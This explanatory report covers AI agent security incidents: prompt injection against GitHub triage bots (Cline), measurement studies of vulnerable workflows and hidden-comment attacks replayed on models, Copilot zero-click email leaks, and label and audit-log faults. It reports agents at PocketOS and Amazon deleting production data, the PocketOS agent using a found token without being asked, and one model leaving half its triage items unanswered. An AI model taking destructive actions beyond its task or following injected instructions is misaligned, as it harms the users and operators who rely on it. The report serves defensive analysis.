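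npm was already moving away from lasting credentials. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) had announced, twelve days before Cline added its bot, that the registry had abolished its oldest type of token and would issue two-hour sessions at login. New packages would require a second login factor by default, but existing packages kept the settings they had.

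### The checks that were missing

In line with least privilege, the triage workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The weakness was a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps between runs to save time. Workflows on a project's main branch share this cache, including those that never use it. The nightly release workflow reused files from it without checking which workflow had put them there. That was reasonable while only the maintainers' own commands ran on the main branch, but like Hardy's compiler, the release workflow became unsafe because of a change elsewhere.

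Cline's automation started the agent without checking who had opened the issue, and let it run commands without any check on whether sorting bug reports required that. A credential meant for nightly test versions could also publish a production release. The two extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and npm ties it to a package. Cline used one publisher and one package for both kinds of release, so seemingly separate tokens had the same scope. Settings or ordinary code could have closed each of these gaps, however Claude interpreted an issue's title.

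In its first reply to Khan, Cline wrote that its production releases required a maintainer's approval and that this had helped reduce exposure. But that approval was a step in Cline's own workflow. The registry required only a token, so anyone who stole one could publish directly without that approval.

### How many projects have the same gap

Wang and colleagues tested whether Cline was unusual. They collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 GitHub repositories (project folders). Every workflow used at least one "AI-assisted" action, a ready-made component that maintainers can add to a workflow. They then built a program that marks any text an outsider can write and follows it through the workflow. It reports a flaw if the text reaches an agent that can act, or if it influences a model's answer that a later command uses, unless an effective control stops outsiders from getting that far.

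Outsiders' text had such a path in 881 workflows, and a control blocked it in 362 of those. The program flagged the remaining 519. The researchers reviewed each by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable, or 3.7% of the workflows they had collected. They judged this by reading the files under a stated threat model and did not attack live projects, so some of the 496 may be hard to exploit in practice. Maintainers had answered 26 reports by the time of writing, and had accepted or fixed the problem in 24. The researchers had prioritized 187 cases for disclosure, but the repositories in 102 of these offered no private way to report a flaw, which would have made those projects harder to warn than Cline.

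The 496 cases vary widely in the harm they could cause. In 419 of them, the route to harm ran through the model's output. In a typical workflow, a model chooses labels for an issue and a script applies whatever it chose. In 391 cases, the possible effects included changes made through GitHub's own functions, which range from a wrong label or a stray comment to edits of the project. In 307 cases, they included running a command or tool. Few of these projects may have had a path to release credentials like Cline's.

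Only 21 of the 1,033 AI-assisted actions that Wang and colleagues examined gave maintainers an explicit way to control who could trigger them. This figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because 301 of the actions did not use a language model and the two most prominent coding agents, from Anthropic and OpenAI, both had such a control. Anthropic's action alone appeared in 5,212 of the workflows.

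The paper's counts also suggest how much a built-in control matters. Dividing the confirmed flaws by the number of workflows that used each action gives these rough rates:

| Action | Control over who can trigger it | Workflows using it | Confirmed flaws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
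| GitHub's AI inference action | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The comparison is not controlled, because maintainers use these actions for different jobs. Copying from one example may also explain some of the last row, since seven of the 26 workflows whose maintainers replied had the same file name and used GitHub's action to process new issues. Still, maintainers seldom added protection of their own. Of the 362 workflows with an effective control, 335 used one built into the action and 56 had one written into the workflow. Cline used Anthropic's action, which had a built-in control, but had set it to admit everyone.

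### Forty-three attacks among 143 million items

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, looked for evidence that people are trying to exploit gaps in workflows. They collected every public issue and pull request (a proposed code change) that users created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. They added some 48 million items, including comments, from an incomplete public archive reaching back to August 2025. They then searched for hidden comments, which appear in an item's raw text but not in its rendered text.

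About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two language models in turn picked out the items that might be addressed to an AI, and a comparison with the projects' own templates removed more than half of those. People then reviewed each of the remaining 5,251. The models had labelled 1,019 of these as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32. The reviewers found another 11 among items the models had labelled differently, for a total of 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items searched. Thirty-nine were in issues and four were in pull requests.

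The attackers chose their targets with some care. More than half of the 43 attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often one that sorted issues. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's workflow. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic. The most common aim was to steal credentials, which 19 attacks tried to do. Another eight tried to control the agent's verdict, for example by getting it to pass an issue that it was supposed to screen.

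Even 43 may overstate the number of hostile campaigns. One account filed 11 of the attacks in its own repositories as bait for other people's agents. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour, so some may have been unannounced tests. In other respects the figure is too low, because the census excludes visible instructions. The flaw at Cline was in how its workflow handled an issue's title, which GitHub displays to everyone, so the census would not have counted an attack through the title alone.

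On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks the researchers found were still online with their hidden text intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. People understand a closed issue to be finished, but any agent that later reads the page still receives the hidden text.

### Whether the attacks would have worked

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five recent models. They gave each model instructions typical of the kind of agent under attack, and mock tools that recorded the actions it attempted without carrying them out. Each model gave one response per attack.

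| Model | Obeyed, fully or in part | Returned no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The model that obeyed in 19% of cases was the smallest and fastest of the five, the kind a project would likely choose for a job that runs on every new issue. It followed four of the eight attempts to dictate a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted every attack but gave no answer to half the items, so an agent built on it would have left those bug reports unsorted.

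Four models had no failures, which is a good result but does not rule out successful attacks. If the attacks were independent trials, zero successes in 43 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 7%, at the 95% confidence level. The attacks were also fixed texts written for other agents and situations. Khan was able to adapt an attack to one workflow, which used Claude Opus 4.5, a large model by the standards of late 2025. Newer models may well be harder to mislead, but the two tests used different attacks, so comparing them cannot show by how much.

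The researchers also replayed every item with the hidden comments removed, and no model obeyed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every attack in the collection sat in a hidden comment, so removing the comments removed the attack. The scoring rule also counted an action as obedience only if the same model did not take it on the stripped version. The finding supports filtering out text that maintainers cannot see, which is easy and worthwhile, but it does not apply to instructions in a visible title.

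### Common exposure, rare attacks

Wang and colleagues counted flaws among workflows that already used AI-assisted actions, whereas Nakibly and Babo counted attacks among all public items, many of which must belong to projects with no agent to attack. Dividing one count by the other would therefore mean little. A project well known for using an agent faces a higher risk per item than one in 3.3 million. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four of the 43 attacks.

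The studies overlap on one project, OpenAI's Codex. Wang and colleagues use its issue-labelling workflow as their main example of the flaw, and OpenAI acknowledged their report. Nakibly and Babo found two hidden attacks on the triage agent in the same repository, from 3 and 4 April 2026, and in the replay GPT-5.6 Luna followed the instructions in both. Neither study shows that an attack succeeded against the live Codex workflow.

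So most exposed projects have probably never been attacked, and a maintainer could reasonably rank this risk below more ordinary security work. But the rarity of attacks offers little protection once an agent can reach something valuable. If Cline's stolen token came from the triage workflow, one attacker in seven weeks was enough to steal it.

### Repairs, and hidden text that projects now rely on

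Restricting who can trigger an agent works well when the agent reviews code for the project's own members, but less well for a triage bot, whose purpose is to read strangers' reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that a maintainer could approve each issue first, but the maintainer would then have to do much of the reading the bot was meant to save. They also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's text out of the maintainer's instructions, but the model still reads it.

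For triage, the stronger repairs limit the damage a bad decision can do. An agent that labels issues needs to read them and add labels, but it does not need to run arbitrary commands or share a cache with the release workflow. A deterministic check can compare the model's answer with a fixed list of permitted labels and discard anything else. A stranger might still get a report mislabelled, but a maintainer can correct that in seconds. Wang and colleagues do not count prompts that merely tell a model to ignore injected instructions as a defense.

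Projects have started to depend on hidden text. Two-thirds of the 2,281 AI-directed texts that Nakibly and Babo confirmed were messages from projects to their own agents, used to claim a task, pass on work or record a result. Their frequency in new issues and pull requests grew fivefold between June and September 2026. A filter that removes all hidden comments would break these workflows, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only those written by outsiders.

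These messages also depend on a new trust assumption, that a note in the project's format came from the project, although anyone who can comment can copy the format. The researchers found 47 notes in these formats across ten projects that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copy a project's real format, and they did not examine whether the programs that read the notes verify who posted them.

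## Office mail and files: Microsoft 365 Copilot

An email from a stranger used to have no effect unless the recipient acted on it. A conventional email attack needs the recipient to click a link, download a file or type a password into a fake website, according to a United Nations University article on Copilot, so offices trained their staff not to do those things. Some attacks on phones needed no click, but they exploited faults that the software's maker could correct.

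Offices also relied on confidentiality labels. An organisation can label an email or a document "Confidential" and write data loss prevention (DLP) rules that restrict what software does with labelled material. The label protects the document only if every program that handles the document checks for the label and applies the rules. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist, told the technology news site The Stack that most senior executives believe they have met their duty of care once they apply a label.

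After an incident, offices check the audit log. The server that stores a file writes an entry whenever someone opens it, so an investigator can see what a departing employee read in their last week. If the log has no entry for a file, the investigator assumes that the employee did not open it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It gave people a new way to reach their mail and files, and all three assumptions have since failed in it. In the EchoLeak case, an outsider could have used an email to steal data. The other two cases were ordinary software faults that required no attacker. Copilot ignored labels in one and left gaps in the log in the other.

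### How Copilot finds its material

A language model's general training doesn't cover a particular firm's mail. When a user asks a question, Copilot therefore searches the organisation's data for relevant passages and copies them into the model's context, the text the model works from when it writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the search can reach the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage and Office files, the organisation's internal SharePoint sites, and the history of Teams chats.

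The search runs with the permissions of the person asking. According to Microsoft's documentation, an item can appear in an answer only if that person already has permission to open it. This deterministic check did not fail in any of the three cases.

Older programs such as Outlook show a message from an unknown sender and the minutes of a board meeting as separate items, and the reader can see where each came from. Copilot's retrieval, however, can put passages from both into the same context because both seem relevant to the question, which makes prompt injection possible.

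### EchoLeak: mail that worked without a click

Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months studying how Copilot worked. In January 2025 its researchers found that an outsider could send an email whose text would lead Copilot to pass data from its context out of the organisation. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, gives the account of Adir Gruss, the company's chief technology officer.

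Before Copilot, the recipient decided whether to act on a message. Copilot bypassed that decision because it could retrieve a message even if the recipient had not read it or did not know the sender. The permission check passed because the user was entitled to the data, but the request came from the outsider, who was not entitled to it. Nothing checked whether the requester and the user were the same person, so Copilot became a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler.

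Microsoft had installed several safeguards against attacks of this sort. Some were meant to recognise instructions in incoming text and others to stop data from leaving, but the researchers got past all of them. Gruss attributed this to the unpredictability of AI and the number of places Microsoft had to defend.

Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that customers could already configure Copilot to ignore mail from outside the organisation, but that the default configuration left most of them at risk. Ordinary code can easily enforce a rule based on where a message came from. However, this rule makes Copilot less useful to a law firm or a sales team, whose most important mail comes from outsiders.

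Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, discovered further problems in May and completed the patch that month. Gruss thought five months was a very long time for a flaw like this. He said some of the time was spent finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of vulnerability to them.

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June 2025. In the copy of the entry held by GCVE (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rates it at 7.5. Both judged that an attack would be easy to carry out and would seriously compromise confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker might be able to alter some data.

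Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in an assessment dated 14 June. Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records, so its statement is some evidence that no customers were affected, but the company did not explain how it had checked.

Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack of its kind on a widely used AI product. Willison (2025) considered it an extended version of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He argues that such a leak becomes possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. An office assistant is of little use without private data, and many people want it to read mail from outsiders, so designers are mainly left with blocking the ways to send data out.

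### More leaks in 2026

Security flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot have proved difficult to close. On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak, a set of three more zero-click flaws in the product. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the same team had found EchoLeak, and quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made."

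AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three attacks that each began with an email the recipient never opened. The email stayed in the inbox until the user asked Copilot an ordinary question and retrieval picked it up. "Zero-click" here means that the user does nothing beyond normal use of Copilot. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out, and one got past a block on outgoing traffic that Microsoft had documented as part of the product. Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

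Cato knows of no real attacks that used these flaws. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal victims' data, but the attacks on record are the researchers' own demonstrations.

Researchers reported two other Copilot leaks earlier in the year. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described one in June that required a single click. In August the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws involving malicious links and Copilot's stored memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Training people not to follow strange links would have offered some protection against SearchLeak and probably against CoSnitch, but none against EchoLeak or ReLeak.

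### Confidential mail in two folders

Before Copilot, a person who opened a confidential email saw the label and could decide not to repeat the contents elsewhere. As a substitute for that discretion, Microsoft built a data loss prevention (DLP) rule specifically for Copilot. An administrator chooses the labels, and Copilot must then leave the content of any item with those labels out of its answers, though it may still list the item as a source.

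In early 2026, Copilot picked up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in service advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) found no sign that other folders had the same problem. The fault was in the ordinary code that should have withheld the messages, not in the model that summarised them.

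Customers discovered the fault. Office365ITPros dates their first reports to 21 January, and *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) gives the same date for its detection. The Stack was less sure, because Microsoft's alerts described the problem as ongoing since 21 January, which could be the date of either the first complaints or an update that broke the rule.

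The alerts also show that Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the fault on 3 February. If customers had first complained on 21 January, Microsoft took 13 days to recognise the problem. TechInformed reported that by 20 February the fix had reached most, but not all, of the affected environments.

Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which could easily mean that its summaries were poor. The Stack suggests that this mild wording helped the alert go largely unnoticed for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer reported the fault.

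A simple test would have caught the bug. Office365ITPros points out that every confidential email a person sends leaves a copy in Sent Items, so a tester only has to send one and ask Copilot about it. The site tried this with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". The fix had already arrived by then, so Copilot correctly replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

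ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". The policies did stay as administrators had written them, but for about four weeks Copilot did not follow them in those two folders. The public incident record does not show how many organisations or emails the fault involved, or when it began. Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed internal boundaries. Nobody has reported a specific harm to a customer.

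### What the label rule never covered

Even when the rule worked as designed, it covered only some of the ways labelled material could reach Copilot. Microsoft introduced the rule in November 2024 and extended it in stages. The table combines Microsoft's current documentation, its notice about email, and its *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

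| Labelled material | Does the rule for Copilot apply? |
|---|---|
| Files in SharePoint and OneDrive | Yes |
| Email sent since 1 January 2025 | Yes, with a preview in June 2025 and general release planned for August 2025 |
| Older email | No |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored elsewhere, including on a laptop | Only after an update planned for April and May 2026 |
| Calendar invitations | No |
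| Files that a user uploads with a question | No, because DLP does not scan them |

The gap for files on a laptop arose because the component that enforced the rule looked up each file's label online, using the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address. A file on a laptop has no such address, so the lookup could not work, even though the Office program that had the file open could read its label. Microsoft's update has the Office program pass the label directly to that component.

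These were documented limits, not bugs, and an administrator who read the documentation could have planned for them. But someone who believes that a label protects a document wherever it is stored or used has no reason to look for exceptions. Copilot gave users a new way to reach existing documents, and Microsoft had to build controls for it separately, one item type and storage location at a time. Any control that an organisation wrote for older ways of reaching documents also needs to be checked, because it may not apply to Copilot at all.

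### File reads missing from the audit log

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio, was testing a product that depended on Microsoft's audit log. He was trying to generate log entries with Copilot when he noticed that it sometimes summarised a file without leaving any record that it had used the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* adds that a user could also cause this deliberately, for any file, with a simple request about the form of the answer.

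In the older arrangement, the file server recorded reads because it had to deliver a file before anyone could read it. When someone reads a file through Copilot, the log entry is supposed to show an interaction with the assistant rather than a person opening the file. Korman thinks this is the right design, but an investigator who searches only for the older kind of entry will miss reads through Copilot even when logging works perfectly.

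Microsoft has not published the cause of the missing entries. Whether an entry appeared depended on the form of Copilot's answer, so the logging was probably tied to what Copilot displayed and not to what it had retrieved. An audit log should record access when the software fetches the content, before the model writes anything, so that neither the model's answer nor a user's instructions about it can affect the record.

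Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the gap about a year before Korman did, but Microsoft had not fixed it. Microsoft changed Copilot's behaviour within days of Korman's report. On 2 August it told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", the level below "critical", and on 14 August told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE number, at first explaining that it reserves these for fixes that require customers to act. But EchoLeak had received a number two months earlier, although customers had nothing to do. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reported that Microsoft had published the EchoLeak notice purely for transparency. Microsoft then gave Korman a second reason, that the audit flaw was not critical.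 Korman accepts that this is consistent with the company's policy but considers the policy a bad one.

Korman's objection seems right. Although customers had no patch to install, they did need to reconsider their records. An American hospital may use the log to help comply with the health privacy law HIPAA, and a company may produce it as evidence in a lawsuit. Both need to know that, for some period before 18 August 2025, a missing entry did not prove that nobody had read the file.

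Almost all public information about this case comes from Pistachio, which sells tools for detecting suspicious behaviour by employees and so benefits from attention to the subject. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* therefore describes the flaw with "reportedly" and "allegedly". But Pistachio quotes Microsoft's replies and says Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated its severity, so there is little reason to doubt that it existed.

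It is unknown whether the logging gap harmed anyone, and it may remain so, because the evidence would have been in the missing entries. The gap also makes it harder to confirm that nobody exploited EchoLeak. If Bargury found the gap in mid-2024, customers' logs were already unreliable in the first months of 2025, when EchoLeak was still open. No public source establishes whether an EchoLeak attack would have gone unlogged, but customers could not treat a clean log from those months as proof that no attack had occurred.

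Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, soon had a similar fault. Datadog Security Labs found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025 the tool did not log certain administrative actions, including changes to how agents were shared and how their users logged in. Microsoft rated this flaw important too and fixed it by 5 October. Datadog later found that two of the four kinds of event it had reported were again not being logged consistently.

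### Only what users could already open

Microsoft's main reply was that the label fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." This is probably correct, based on the published facts. The messages were in the folders of the users who had written them, and Copilot searched with each user's own permissions, so no colleague could have used the fault to read somebody else's drafts.

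The reply does not show that the fault was harmless. Copilot cannot retrieve documents that the user has no permission to open, so the label rule matters only for documents that the user can open. If permission to open a document were enough for Copilot to use it, the rule would have no purpose. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a company that wants to keep personal data covered by European privacy law out of Copilot's summaries. A summary can reach people who would not receive the original, because a user may paste it into a message without noticing that one sentence came from a confidential email.

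The reply doesn't address the problem with the audit log, which exists largely to record what authorised people do. For example, an employee who downloads client files before joining a competitor usually has permission to open all of them. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the person who stood to gain was an outsider with no permission to open anything. Copilot's permission check protected one employee's files from another, but it could not protect them from an outsider whose text had entered the context of someone allowed to read them.

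A user may also have permission to open a file but be unlikely to find it. A salary spreadsheet in a badly configured shared folder may be open to the whole company and still go unread for years because nobody knows it is there. Copilot can find it in response to a question about pay. Administrators can use a Microsoft setting called Restricted Content Discovery to hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. Microsoft also recommends label rules. According to its *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*, without such rules Copilot processes every document that a user can access, so a single compromised account "becomes an AI-powered data exfiltration tool". A thief with a stolen password can ask Copilot where the valuable documents are instead of searching the folders by hand.

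## Cloud credentials used by coding agents: PocketOS and Amazon

Firms run their rented servers using tokens, which, much like passwords, work for anyone who has them. When a request arrives, the cloud provider checks that the token is valid and permits the action, then carries it out. The provider can't tell whether the sender understands the command or meant to give it, and relies on the customer to ensure both.

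That was a reasonable trust assumption while commands came from engineers and scripts. An engineer who deletes a database usually knows what it is for. A script is written by a person in advance and does the same thing in production that it did in testing. A coding agent makes up new commands as it works, like an engineer, but sends them at the speed of a script, so a command can run before any person has thought about it.

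The slowness of manual work also used to give some protection. An engineer who deletes something by hand has to find it, read its name and click through a page or two, and may notice along the way that it is the wrong thing. No provider listed this as a safeguard, but it probably prevented many accidents.

### Why a dashboard asks for confirmation and an API often does not

Customers can usually control a cloud service through a dashboard (a web page with buttons) or by having a program send requests to the provider's application programming interface (API). Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and databases, used to require customers to confirm a deletion made on the dashboard, then wait 48 hours before erasing the data so they could still undo the deletion. If the same request came through the API, Railway erased the data immediately and offered no way to undo it.

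Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of what went wrong at PocketOS, that the API had always run a command once the program sending it had proved its identity. Customers' automated release pipelines depended on this. An unattended script has nobody to answer a confirmation prompt, so if Railway had added one, programmers would have written code that always answered yes.

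As Abdelwahab acknowledges, the safeguards were on the surfaces "a person actually clicks through." Agents mostly use the API, directly or through a command-line tool, because they work with text more easily than with buttons. An agent could therefore bypass the safeguards without intending to.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database on Railway. A coding agent deleted the database on Friday, 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Jer Crane, the founder, described the deletion in a long public post that weekend. The details of what the agent did come from Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

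The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes before they reach production, the version customers use. The agent found credentials that did not match and, although nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk.

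To do this, the agent needed a token. It searched the files it could reach and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted every other action on the account, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway's API accepted the request, and the whole operation took nine seconds.

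The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared along with the database, and the most recent copy it could restore was three months old. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evaluations for it. Abdelwahab describes such evaluations for Railway's built-in assistant, but they would not have covered a request from another company's agent.

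On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

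Railway restored the database shortly afterwards, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer got all of its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

### What the agent wrote afterwards

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In what Crane calls a written confession, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It then listed the rules it had broken.

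The model's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. A model generates an explanation from the conversation so far, as it does any other text, and by then the conversation included the disaster and a founder demanding reasons. The explanation is plausible, since it fits a staging task that ended with the loss of a production disk, but the sequence of actions is stronger evidence for Crane's case.

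One rule quoted in the reply prohibited the agent from running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of source code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. A careful employee would see that the rule applied even more to a customer database, but an ordinary code filter that enforced the rule literally would have let the request through. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are advisory and that enforcement has to happen in the token system and the API. This seems right whether one reads the rule literally or broadly.

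### Where the founder and the provider disagree

Crane wrote in the middle of the outage and Abdelwahab wrote after the recovery, which explains some of the differences between them.

| Point in dispute | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have used a weaker token? | No, every token had full power | Yes, but the process made it hard to see which one to pick |
| Where were the backups? | On the deleted volume | Railway also kept disaster copies at another site |
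| Which part of Railway failed? | The design of the API, the tokens and the backups | A "legacy endpoint" that lacked the dashboard's delay |

Both are partly right about tokens. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or one project, and even for one environment within a project, so Crane was wrong to write that nobody could limit a token by environment. But Crane also wanted to limit what a token can do, and these options only limit where it works. Of the token types Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside applications has detailed permissions for what a token can do.

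The difference matters because PocketOS wanted to manage domains, presumably including those of its live service. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS might not have been able to manage those domains with it. A token limited to production could have managed them but, by Abdelwahab's description, might still have been able to delete the production volume. Under the principle of least privilege, the token should have been able to change domains and do nothing else.

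Some of Railway's customers blame the way the key was stored. One reply in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, said that people would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file. Leaving it there was a real mistake by PocketOS. But people can look after a credential properly only if they know its scope, and Crane says that nobody at PocketOS knew this was a production key and that the company would never have stored it if they had.

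Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate copies in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the API deletion made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. These copies saved the data, but they did little to help the rental companies on Saturday, because PocketOS did not know about them and Railway took more than a day to confirm that they were usable. Crane wants providers to publish how quickly they can recover a customer's data.

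The word "legacy" understates the problem, because Abdelwahab said the API had always performed deletions immediately and that customers' pipelines relied on this.

### Railway's changes

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through the API, as it already did for deletions requested on the dashboard. It also delays deleting the backups and has promised to make each token's scope clearer when a customer creates one.

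The delay would have been long enough at PocketOS, where Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes. The delay is a deterministic check that does not depend on who sent the command or why. However, it covers only deletion and helps only if someone notices in time. An agent could still overwrite every booking with wrong data, and a firm might not notice for weeks that a rarely used archive was gone.

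Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person's phone. Many dashboards make users type the name of the thing they are about to delete. This slows a person down and makes them read the name, but an agent can type it instantly.

Railway also encourages customers to connect their agents through a newer service. A person logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and Railway issues short-lived tokens that the computer never stores. The service has a fixed set of tools, which rules out some actions, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong. The service also doesn't remove old tokens from a customer's files. The agent at PocketOS found a powerful token on the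 disk by itself, and another agent could do the same if such a token is still there. Cline had a similar problem when npm kept accepting a token that the maintainers thought they had deleted.

### Thirteen hours at Amazon

The PocketOS agent obtained a credential that nobody had meant to give it, whereas the Amazon agent, if the reporting is correct, received an engineer's permissions by default.

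Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells an agentic coding tool called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the tool chose to delete and rebuild an environment.

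The newspaper added that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. The event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, one of two in mainland China. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It called the interruption brief but gave no duration of its own. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user changes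 the setting, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident, mainly about where in Amazon it happened. The newspaper's sources said another assistant, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part in it. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

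### What would settle the argument

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests, since both describe an engineer with more permissions than intended. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The accounts mostly disagree about which fact to call the cause, and Amazon's internal records could resolve much of that disagreement.

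Kiro's record of the session should show whether it requested approval before deleting the environment. If the engineer approved the deletion, a person could have stopped it. If the engineer had turned off approval requests, the failure lay in that setting. If Kiro deleted the environment without a required approval, Amazon's explanation would be wrong. The server's request log might be less useful, because an agent using an engineer's permissions can appear in it as that engineer.

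Knowing the rules on second approval would also help in judging Amazon's diagnosis. If an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand without a colleague's approval, the gap already existed and the diagnosis is fair. If changes made by hand needed approval but changes made through Kiro did not, introducing the agent removed the check. After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. This remedy fits either explanation because peer review also guards against careless people, though The Decoder questions whether it is consistent with a verdict of user error. The change does suggest that any earlier requirement for approval was a custom that software did not enforce.

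Amazon's broadest claim is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That is true, but it doesn't show how often it would happen. An engineer asked to repair a cost-reporting service would probably hesitate before deleting the whole environment. To find out whether agents make destructive mistakes more often, Amazon would have to count them per production change, for people and for agents with similar permissions. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no such count.

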